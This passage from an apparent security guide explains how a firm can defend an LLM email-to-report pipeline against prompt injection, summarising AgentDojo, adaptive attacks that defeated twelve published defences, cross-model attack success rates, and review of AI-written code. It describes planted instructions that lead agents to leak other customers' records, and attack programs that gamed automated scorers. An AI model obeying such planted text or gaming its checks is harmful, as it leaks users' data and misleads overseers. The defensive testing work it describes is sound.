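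Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six simpler designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). All six require that untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any action that matters. In one pattern, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. In another, a separate model reads each document in isolation and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. The paper's case studies show which functions a developer would lose, but they give no figure comparable to CaMeL's. Microsoft, which took part in the work, describes the patterns as reliable only for specific scenarios.

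The email-to-report firm has an easier job than the makers of a general assistant. It does the same thing with every PDF, so its developers can write the program once. A model without tools reads the PDF and fills in fixed fields, such as product, period, quantity and price. Software rejects any value that doesn't fit, and the model that writes the report never sees the PDF itself. Product names must come from a fixed list, because a free-text field could contain an instruction.

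This also has a drawback. If a customer writes that the figures exclude its Polish branch, the report will leave that out unless a person adds it.

### One real attack among a hundred alarms

Microsoft gives no error rates for its detector, so the rates here are invented. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hostile emails and flags 1% of harmless ones. The firm runs it on 100,000 emails, 10 of which are hostile.

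- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

About one alarm in 106 is real when the detector catches 95% of attacks. Better detection would hardly change this, because a detector that caught all ten attacks would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, since there would be about 100 false alarms and nearly 9% of all alarms would be real.

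If the firm deleted every flagged email, it would lose about 105 harmless emails from customers waiting for reports for each attack it stopped. Microsoft acknowledges in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* that detectors sometimes block legitimate work. It gives developers the option to block flagged content or send it to a person.

Volume determines whether review is practical. Reviewing the whole batch at five minutes an alarm would take 84 hours. A firm that receives 120 emails a day would get one or two alarms daily, which is manageable. But a real attack would arrive only about every 83 days, after some 100 false alarms, and by then the reviewer may be approving everything without looking. The security lead can counter this by sending an unannounced, harmless test PDF every week or two.

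At 2,000 emails a day, the retailer would get 20 false alarms and over an hour and a half of extra work. It could let the chatbot answer flagged emails without access to the order system and pass any that need a lookup to staff. A false alarm would then delay an email rather than lose it.

A single attacker might also send all ten hostile emails. If the detector's misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and an attacker who reworded each failed attempt would have a better chance. It therefore makes sense to handle a flagged email with extra care, but not to give the model more access when an email isn't flagged.

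### The completed playbook for the hostile PDF

The firm can now fill in the steps of PB-01. The limits are again invented. Steps 3 to 8 also apply to the text of the email itself.

1. The mail server accepts only PDFs of up to 10 MB and 50 pages. It tells the sender why it has rejected a file.
2. The PDF process runs without internet access and stops after 60 seconds. It discards scripts, embedded files, links and images.
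3. Software deletes invisible characters, marks the text as customer content and saves the mark with it. It makes a separate normalised copy for the detector.
4. The detector checks that copy. After an alarm, the system holds the report, and within four working hours the duty analyst compares the visible page with the extracted text.
5. A model with no tools and no access to customer records turns the text into fixed fields. Software rejects unknown products and any quantity, price or date in the wrong format.
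6. The software that received the email ties the job to the sender's account. The database refuses requests for any other customer's records.
7. A separate model writes the report from the fields and the recipient's own records. It never receives the PDF's text.
8. Software keeps only headings, paragraphs and tables, and encodes special characters. The server can connect only to the model supplier, the database and the mail server.

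| Field | PB-01 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A new file type or source of text; a change to the model, prompt, account, data or permitted destinations; an alert |
| Owner | Head of reporting; the mail administrator carries out step 1 and the database administrator step 6 |
| Test | On every build, the permission test and sample files for steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8; before release and after each change, PI-04 with the detector switched off |
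| Detection | A refused record request, a blocked outside connection, or a PDF with many invisible characters |
| Response | Stop reports to that sender; keep the PDF, prompt and log; search for the same text in other customers' files; withdraw affected reports; call the owner and the privacy lead; if the supplier's service is at fault, stop all reports until it confirms a fix |
| Residual risk | False figures can distort the sender's own report, and a record filed under the wrong customer can leak; the managing director decides |
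| Review date | 1 April 2027, or sooner if a trigger occurs |

PI-04 runs with the detector off because a detector that caught the test PDF would hide any fault in the later steps. If the firm can't build everything at once, it should start with step 6, then steps 5 and 7, because none of them depends on recognising an attack.

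## Prompt injection testing: the AgentDojo benchmark and adaptive attacks

PI-04, the test in the hostile PDF playbook, so far uses one harmless PDF containing a request for a dummy customer's record. If the system passes, the firm knows only that one request in one wording failed. A customer who wanted a rival's sales figures could keep sending PDFs, changing each one based on the system's response to the last. Public benchmarks have the same weakness, and research on them shows how to design a better test.

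### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that the CaMeL researchers later used. Each case puts an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace, with tools that read and change the data there. The agent receives a user's task, such as counting the day's appointments. An email or other text the agent will read contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send a security code to an outside address.

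When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects its answer and the changed data. One check decides whether the agent did the user's task, and another whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second model as the judge, because an instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores:

- *benign utility:* the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
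- *utility under attack:* the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- *targeted attack success rate:* the share of attacked cases in which it does what the attacker wanted

Usefulness and safety need separate scores because an agent that refuses every request is safe but useless. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is unable to complete the attacker's task. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and one likely reason is that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo therefore also gives agents the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests to check whether they can do them.

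The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 cases: 40 × 6 in the office, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. The 2026 version has more than 900.

One of the best defences in 2024 was a simple filter that made the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, then blocked the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The filter can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the user's task, which was true of 17% of the cases. The email-to-report system is exposed to such attacks because it has to open customer records and send reports.

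Addressing the agent by the wrong model name in the planted text also cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 24%. A firm that reuses an old test after changing models could record an improvement only because the test still uses the old model's name.

Debenedetti and colleagues expected fixed attacks to become outdated, so they built AgentDojo to let others add new ones. Many developers of defences still used the attacks supplied with it.

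### Twelve published defences, retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attackers proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded, and revised the most promising attempts. Some attackers were programs and others were people, more than 500 of whom entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

On AgentDojo, the search program could query the system up to 800 times in each of 80 cases. The researchers tested several other defences on different benchmarks, so the rates below can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

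| Type of defence | Defences | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: mark outside text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for the first two; 96% and 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign; 100% for the others |
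| Filtering: a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% for PIGuard; 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge: a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero missed attacks reported for Data Sentinel | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; 95% for MELON when the attacker knew its design |

The results are a little less uniform than the headline figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no protection, but on GPT-5 Mini the search program succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which is still poor protection. PIGuard sharply reduced performance on ordinary tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro completing 39% of them, down from 74%.

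The GPT-5 Mini results also show the limits of a fixed test. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on the model, even without a defence, so a developer who added a filter and measured a 0% attack success rate would have learned nothing about the filter.

The fixed tests had overstated protection for several reasons. Developers had often trained or tuned their defences on attacks much like those in the test. The test sets were small, and a real attacker can try attacks outside them. The fixed tests also gave the attacker far fewer tries.

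The search program did better than the standard attack partly because it learned from earlier queries, not only because it had more tries. With Spotlighting on the MetaSecAlign model, the standard attack worked in 1% of cases and the search program worked in 99%, with half of those successes coming within 37 queries. If each query had only a 1% chance of working, 37 queries would have broken about 31% of the cases (1 − 0.99³⁷).

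The human contestants together beat all 29 scenarios that they and the search program both attempted, while the program beat 69%. The comparison favours the people, because there were hundreds of them and the program had only one run at each scenario. Even so, a firm that relied on the program alone would have judged nearly a third of those scenarios safe.

These results weaken the case for steps 3 and 4 of the email-to-report firm's playbook, which mark and scan outside text. They provide little evidence about steps 5 to 7, which keep that text away from the report model and restrict its data. The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

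### Attack success rates in 2026

The security firm Gray Swan has run the largest published test of planted instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

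Those are rates per attempt. Contestants got through Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, and that figure matters more to a firm whose attacker needs only one success. The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because contestants could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for.

Developers now publish rates for several attempts as well as for one. The figures in this table come from Anthropic's own system cards, the safety documents it issues with its models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the oldest set, VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the rest.

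| Test | Model | Success in one attempt | Success within more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very strong" attacks from Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200; 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
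| The same benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| The same benchmark | Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% in 15 |
| The same benchmark | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% in 15 |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. In the last test, Opus 5 improved greatly on Opus 4.8, and choosing a different supplier could change the rate tenfold. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

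The success of an attack also depends heavily on the kind of work the model is doing. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but attacks succeeded most of the time when it operated a screen. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare 13 models on two routes of attack and see whether a security ranking from one holds for the other. None of these tests involves customers' PDFs and market reports, so the firm can use the published rates to choose a model but not to approve its own system.

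OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed against about 1 in 10,000 injections typed by the user and 1 in 35 contained in other text it read. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the previous generation. The 97.13% figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0% in 15 attempts without knowing how many attempts OpenAI's test allowed.

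PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks, succeeded against the leading models of every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in that result, but no model resisted every attack in the Gray Swan contest either.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest plausible rate, the team asks which rate *p* would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

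(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

When no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. For the 129 browser scenarios, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

A rate of 1% is less comforting than it sounds. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt:

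| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A system can therefore block all 300 test attacks even if an attacker would probably beat it within 100 tries. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate for an adaptive attacker as still a meaningful risk.

These calculations assume independent attempts with the same chance of success, and real attempts break that assumption in three ways. The first is in the test itself. If the firm runs one PDF 300 times, it measures that PDF's success rate very precisely but learns almost nothing about other PDFs. If it runs 30 different PDFs ten times each, the upper bound on the share of PDFs that ever work is closer to 10% than 1%, because only 30 were tested. That bound also assumes the 30 are a fair sample of what attackers would write.

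Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 4.7% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 would grow to 38% in 10 attempts and 99% in 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while repeated attempts added little in the harder ones.

An attacker who adapts has the opposite effect. He drops what failed and builds on what came close, so his fiftieth attempt is more likely to succeed than his first. A success rate measured on first attempts therefore understates the danger, and no formula can correct it unless the tester knows how fast the attacker learns. The only remedy is to let someone adapt their attacks during the test and to report how many attempts they needed.

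The firm can limit how many tries a customer gets. It receives about 120 emails a day, so a customer who sent 100 strange PDFs would stand out. But he could practise elsewhere on the same supplier's model, or even on a different model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% of them worked on each of the other models.

### The testing playbook

The firm records its testing as PB-02, owned by the security lead. The tester writes a test for each threat library entry in which a model reads outside text, taking the route from the threat actor field and the harm from the consequence field. For MR-01, the test is a PDF containing instructions to obtain another customer's record. For MR-06, in which a report reveals the model's instructions, the tester puts a unique phrase in those instructions and searches the reports for it.

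The tester then defines success as a forbidden action or disclosure. Odd wording, such as the set phrase that StruQ's original test counted as a successful attack, is a poor measure. A report that begins with a strange apology may have leaked nothing, and one that looks normal may contain a competitor's figures. The Gray Swan contest required attacks to be concealed in this way in most scenarios, and contestants still succeeded thousands of times.

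A fixed regression set runs after every change to the model, prompt, tools or settings. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a study in which users attacked 15 models over several turns of chat. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the attack success rate from 88%. The firm should therefore store every setting with the test result.

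Adaptive testing needs a schedule because teams are unlikely to find time for it otherwise. Gray Swan held six rounds of its contest between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That pace suits companies that release models. A small firm could manage two rounds a year, plus one before connecting a new tool.

Testers should know every defence in place, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, since an attacker may find out what the defences are. They should also record how many attempts they made and which tools they used. A round with no successful attacks may only mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) notes that earlier attack programs that trained themselves by trial and error found no successful attacks against leading models, although people were beating models of that class.

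Each finding becomes a permanent test, but the team should first group findings by cause. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. In the Gray Swan data, 63 successful texts were small variations on one template from one contestant. Counting them as 63 weaknesses would distort the statistics and the repair list.

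Permanent tests also need repeated runs, because many attacks in the contest failed when the researchers tried them again. If an attack works one time in ten, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Ready-made attacks have limited value in prompt injection testing. Gray Swan published its test software and 95 successful attacks on an open model, Qwen, but chose ones that hadn't worked on any closed model. A firm that ran them against a commercial model would expect them all to fail, and that result wouldn't show that the model is secure.

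### Release thresholds

A threshold should exist before the test, or the team will be tempted to argue that a bad result is acceptable. The firm might use these:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any disclosure of another customer's data | No release |
| Any earlier finding works again | No release until the team fixes it |
| The database refuses a request for another customer's record | Hold until someone explains the request |
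| Success rate for less serious attacks rises by more than three points | Hold for review |
| Too few reports are correct | Head of reporting decides |

The three-point rule follows a proposal from the Cisco study. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco would hold back a model that gets more than three points worse on the most successful types of attack, and would have people review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that gap. Cisco's tests used chat and no hidden instructions, so the numbers are only a starting point for the firm.

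The three-point rule is unreliable with small tests. If the success rate rose from 2% to 5%, the firm would need about 585 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 runs of each, a rise from two successes to five could easily be luck.

The ban on disclosures doesn't have this problem, because one leak stops the release. If an application has no database restriction behind the ban, its owner would still have to accept the residual risk in writing after a clean test.

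### What the open-source tools automate

Three open-source tools can take over part of this work. They do rather different things, and AgentDojo is worth adding to the comparison.

| Tool | What it automates | What the team supplies | Best use in PB-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, from NVIDIA | Sends a large stock of known attacks to a model and scans the replies for signs of failure | A connection to the model | First check of a new model |
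| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Runs attacks over several turns, using one model to write attempts and another to score the results | A goal, a target and a scoring rule | Adaptive rounds, alongside people |
| promptfoo | Generates tests from a description of the application and runs them with pass or fail checks on each build | A configuration file and custom checks | Regression set |
| AgentDojo | Runs agents in simulated workplaces and checks what they changed | New tasks, data and tools | Comparing designs before building one |

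None of these tools includes a check for whether Northgate Tools can see its competitor's figures. The team has to write that check, and it is easiest to attach to promptfoo because promptfoo can run the firm's own code after each test. A polite report containing leaked figures could pass garak's standard checks.

Automatic scoring also needs human checks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attack programs earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring without achieving the real goal, so they checked the reported successes by hand. The email-to-report firm would have few enough successes to do the same.

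### The test specification for the hostile PDF

The expanded PI-04 replaces the single PDF with 30. As before, the numbers and job titles are invented.

| Field | PI-04 |
|---|---|
| Entry and playbook | MR-01; PB-01 |
| Attacker's goal | Get customer B's record into customer A's report |
| System | A copy of the live system with the same model, prompt, settings and permissions, and dummy data only; detector off |
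| Inputs | 30 ordinary customer PDFs, each with a harmless request for B's record in a different place and wording |
| Marker | B's record contains a product name and a sales figure that appear nowhere else |
| Runs | Each PDF ten times, 300 in all; then the same PDFs without the request, ten times each |
| Attack succeeds if | The database releases B's record to A's job, or either marker appears in A's report or in data sent outside the system |
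| Warning | The database refuses a request for B's record |
| Usefulness | Share of reports with correct figures, scored separately with and without the request |
| Check on the test | Run the PDFs in a weakened copy, where the report model reads the PDF text and can open every record |
| Pass | No successes in 300 runs; every warning explained; at least 285 correct reports in each set |
| When | Before release and after every change to the model, prompt, settings, tools, account or data |
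| Adaptive round | Every six months, two testers who know all the defences make 100 attempts each |
| Records | Versions, settings, PDFs, reports, database log and number of attempts |
| Owner | Security lead; the head of reporting signs the result |

The test checks the database log as well as the report because the model might round B's sales figure or leave it out. The marker would then be missing from the report even though the record had crossed the boundary.

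The weakened copy extends PI-04's original run without the database restriction. It serves the same purpose as AgentDojo's trial, which gives the model the attacker's task as an ordinary request. The tester replaces any PDF that never causes a leak in the weakened copy. If all 30 fail there, the firm has learned that its model resists these particular requests, and it needs better testers to learn more.

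When an adaptive round produces a leak, the tester removes any real data from the successful PDF, then adds it to the set as number 31. The team then looks for the cause. A leak through the full system would mean the database restriction had failed, so the team should call the database administrator first.

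## Reviewing AI-generated code: a firm that set out to double its output

A developer tidying up code with an AI coding assistant could accidentally delete a nearby rule that keeps one customer's sales figures out of another's report. A colleague reviewing the change should notice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened to code review at a company that asked its engineers to double their output.

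### How the company reached its target

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can comment on, and it becomes part of the product once someone merges it. The company did not limit the use of its AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code.

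The study by He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as high.

AI may not have caused all of that. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If everyone had begun splitting work into smaller pieces to please management, the change would appear in both groups and cancel out. By this comparison, AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.46. Starting to use a tool added only about 12%, and the rest came with months of use.

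The company didn't assign the tools at random. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What happened to review

The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

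| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were now 310. People had left about 11 of the 100 unreviewed and now left about 99 of the 310, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

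Reviewers had too much to read, so review became lighter for all code, not just AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in a large set of AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it.

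### Why a flat revert rate says little about security

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company, and the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. If AI had been adding a lot of broken code to the product, developers should have been reverting more changes. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, who acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

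Developers revert a change when they see it break something, but most security flaws don't visibly break anything. Suppose an assistant rewrites the email-to-report firm's database query and leaves out the condition that limits it to one customer. Every report still arrives on time with the right figures, so nobody has a reason to revert the change until someone uses a hostile PDF to request a competitor's record, which might happen years later or never. AI-written pull requests reached about 90% of the total only near the end of the study, which left little time for such flaws to surface.

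A share can also fall while the count rises. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests even though developers were undoing more changes. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are.

The researchers also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, but a vulnerability that nobody found in those two weeks would not show up as a fix.

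### What security benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test both whether code works and whether it is secure. In BaxBench, models build the server side of web applications, and the testers run expert-written attacks against the result. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in real projects. Coding agents solved more than half of the tasks but failed over 70% of the security tests.

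Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed the code that contained it and had an agent write that code again from a description that didn't mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability: writing a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

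Five of the six models produced working code for about 90% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. Even the best model wrote secure code at all three task sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so success on a small task is weak evidence of success on a larger one.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure, because every task comes from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases. The original code would have scored zero, so the benchmark can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Passing the tests doesn't prove that code is secure either. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) objects that SusVibes ignores new flaws an agent might add, and the tests by Wu and colleagues also look only for the original flaw.

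The results by type of flaw are more useful to someone writing a playbook.

| Type of flaw | Attempts that were working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file handling | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Missing or weak access control | 18.3% |
| Making the server contact an address chosen by an attacker | 2.4% |
| Disclosing data that should stay private | 0.7% |

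The last figure is one success in 144 attempts, though these covered only eight vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by the knowledge needed to avoid each kind of vulnerability. A careful programmer checks the size of a memory buffer in any program, but whether a report may show a particular customer's figures depends on the firm's policy, and the task description didn't include one. The email-to-report firm's most serious threat, MR-01, is therefore the kind that coding agents handle worst.

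### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made software that developers install by name from a public registry. Coding models sometimes invent a package name. An attacker can publish malware under that name, and a developer who trusts the model's suggestion will then install it.

Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in 576,000 code samples from 16 models, most of them from 2023 or 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models invented 21.7%, producing 205,474 different invented names in total. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five 2026 models and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, with the open model no longer an outlier. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so changing supplier would not protect a developer from those.

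Attackers have made limited use of invented package names so far. Of 2,282 such names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the 25 to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The firm can reasonably rate this threat as low likelihood and high impact.

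### Passwords in a settings file

Coding assistants also run commands, which sometimes contain passwords. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro, which has a commercial interest in such findings, reported that Claude Code had been saving some of those passwords in a settings file, and that developers had published the file with their code. Shostack's *Appsec roundup* (2026) credits the finding to Shmulik Cohen and Matan Giladi.

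iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains the cause. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it can save the exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, of which 1,122 (about 1%) held at least one real secret. It didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key did.

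Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that Claude Code excludes the file from version control when creating it, so people must have created and uploaded the exposed copies by hand. But that exclusion applies only on the developer's own machine and isn't shared with the project. Claude was also named as co-author of a change to the file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

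Another vendor, GitGuardian, disputes Cherny's account. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 cases and found every secret inside a rule in exactly the form the permission prompt writes. GitGuardian counted 31,088 leaked credentials since January 2025, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. New leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

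### The review playbook

The email-to-report firm records its review process as PB-03, owned by the head of development. The process applies to every change, whether or not it is labelled as AI-written. *Comprehension Audits* traced AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study and reports this as a minimum, so a process that depended on labels would miss many changes.

| Step | What the firm does | What still gets through |
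|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules | Gives the assistant written security rules with every task | Whatever the rules omit or the model doesn't follow |
| 2. Secret scanning | Blocks risky files by name and scans changes for passwords and keys | Passwords that look like ordinary words |
| 3. Static analysis | Runs software that searches the code for dangerous patterns | A missing permission check |
| 4. Dependency check | Confirms that each package exists and is on an approved list | Malware in a new version of an approved package |
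| 5. Independent tests | Runs tests that the same assistant didn't write and can't edit | Misuse that nobody thought of testing |
| 6. Human review | Decides how closely to read a change by what it touches | Flaws in unread changes, and flaws a reader overlooks |
| 7. Approval record | Stores who approved the change and on what evidence | Anything the approver missed |

For step 1, the firm can start from a public set of rules such as Project CodeGuard or the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide. Wu and colleagues tested a much simpler instruction, in which they asked in a single sentence for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

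| Model | Working and secure without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

That is a large gain for one sentence, with little loss of working code. But more than half of the tasks still failed, and the sentence hardly helped with private data or outside connections. The writers of public rules, like those of a source catalogue, don't know what the firm's customers may see, so the firm should add its own rules, such as "the report process may read only the recipient's records" and "the server may contact only these three addresses". These state the policies that the benchmark's descriptions left out, so they should help more than a general reminder, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

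Scanners look for recognisable formats, such as the prefix a cloud provider puts on its keys, so they miss many of the secrets in step 2. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907, or 81%, so running both is worthwhile. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) describes a study by another vendor, Hush Security, in which 55% of the secrets written into coding agents' configuration files had no recognisable format.

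Blocking the settings file by name avoids this problem, since the software doesn't need to recognise what is inside. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows how to do this on GitLab and describes two limits. The block applies only to newly added files, so the firm has to remove existing copies first. A block set for a group of projects doesn't apply to projects already in the group. If a password has leaked, the firm must replace it, because the version history keeps deleted files.

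Static analysis is good at finding known dangerous functions but poor at detecting omissions. Every remaining line in the rewritten database query is valid, and only someone who knows the firm's policy can tell that a condition is missing. Wu and colleagues similarly scored code by attacking the running program, because analysers match patterns in code rather than test its behaviour.

The dependency check should not rely only on whether a name is in the registry, because an attacker may have registered an invented name. With an approved list, a person has to decide whether to allow each new package, and can check its age, its maintainers and whether its name is one letter away from that of a popular package. More than half of Churilov's 104 shared names were one edit away from a real package name. The check should use the name in the install command, because some packages have a different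 name inside the code. Churilov's earlier counts were too high partly because he had treated those names as invented.

Helping the model look up packages isn't enough by itself. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving eight models retrieved information cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of the models were very small, so these rates are higher than a leading assistant's would be.

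One case in the benchmark shows why the model that writes the code should not also write the tests in step 5. Kimi-K3 rewrote a whole source file for importing archives, then wrote 33 checks of its own work and fixed a fault they exposed. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model's checks covered damaged archives but not malicious ones, which its code also failed to handle.

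The firm already has an independent test for its worst case, the permission test in PB-01, which would catch the rewritten query on the next build. The test would stop being useful if the assistant could "repair" a failure by changing the expected result, so only the security lead can approve changes to tests that come from the threat library.

### Seventy hours of reading

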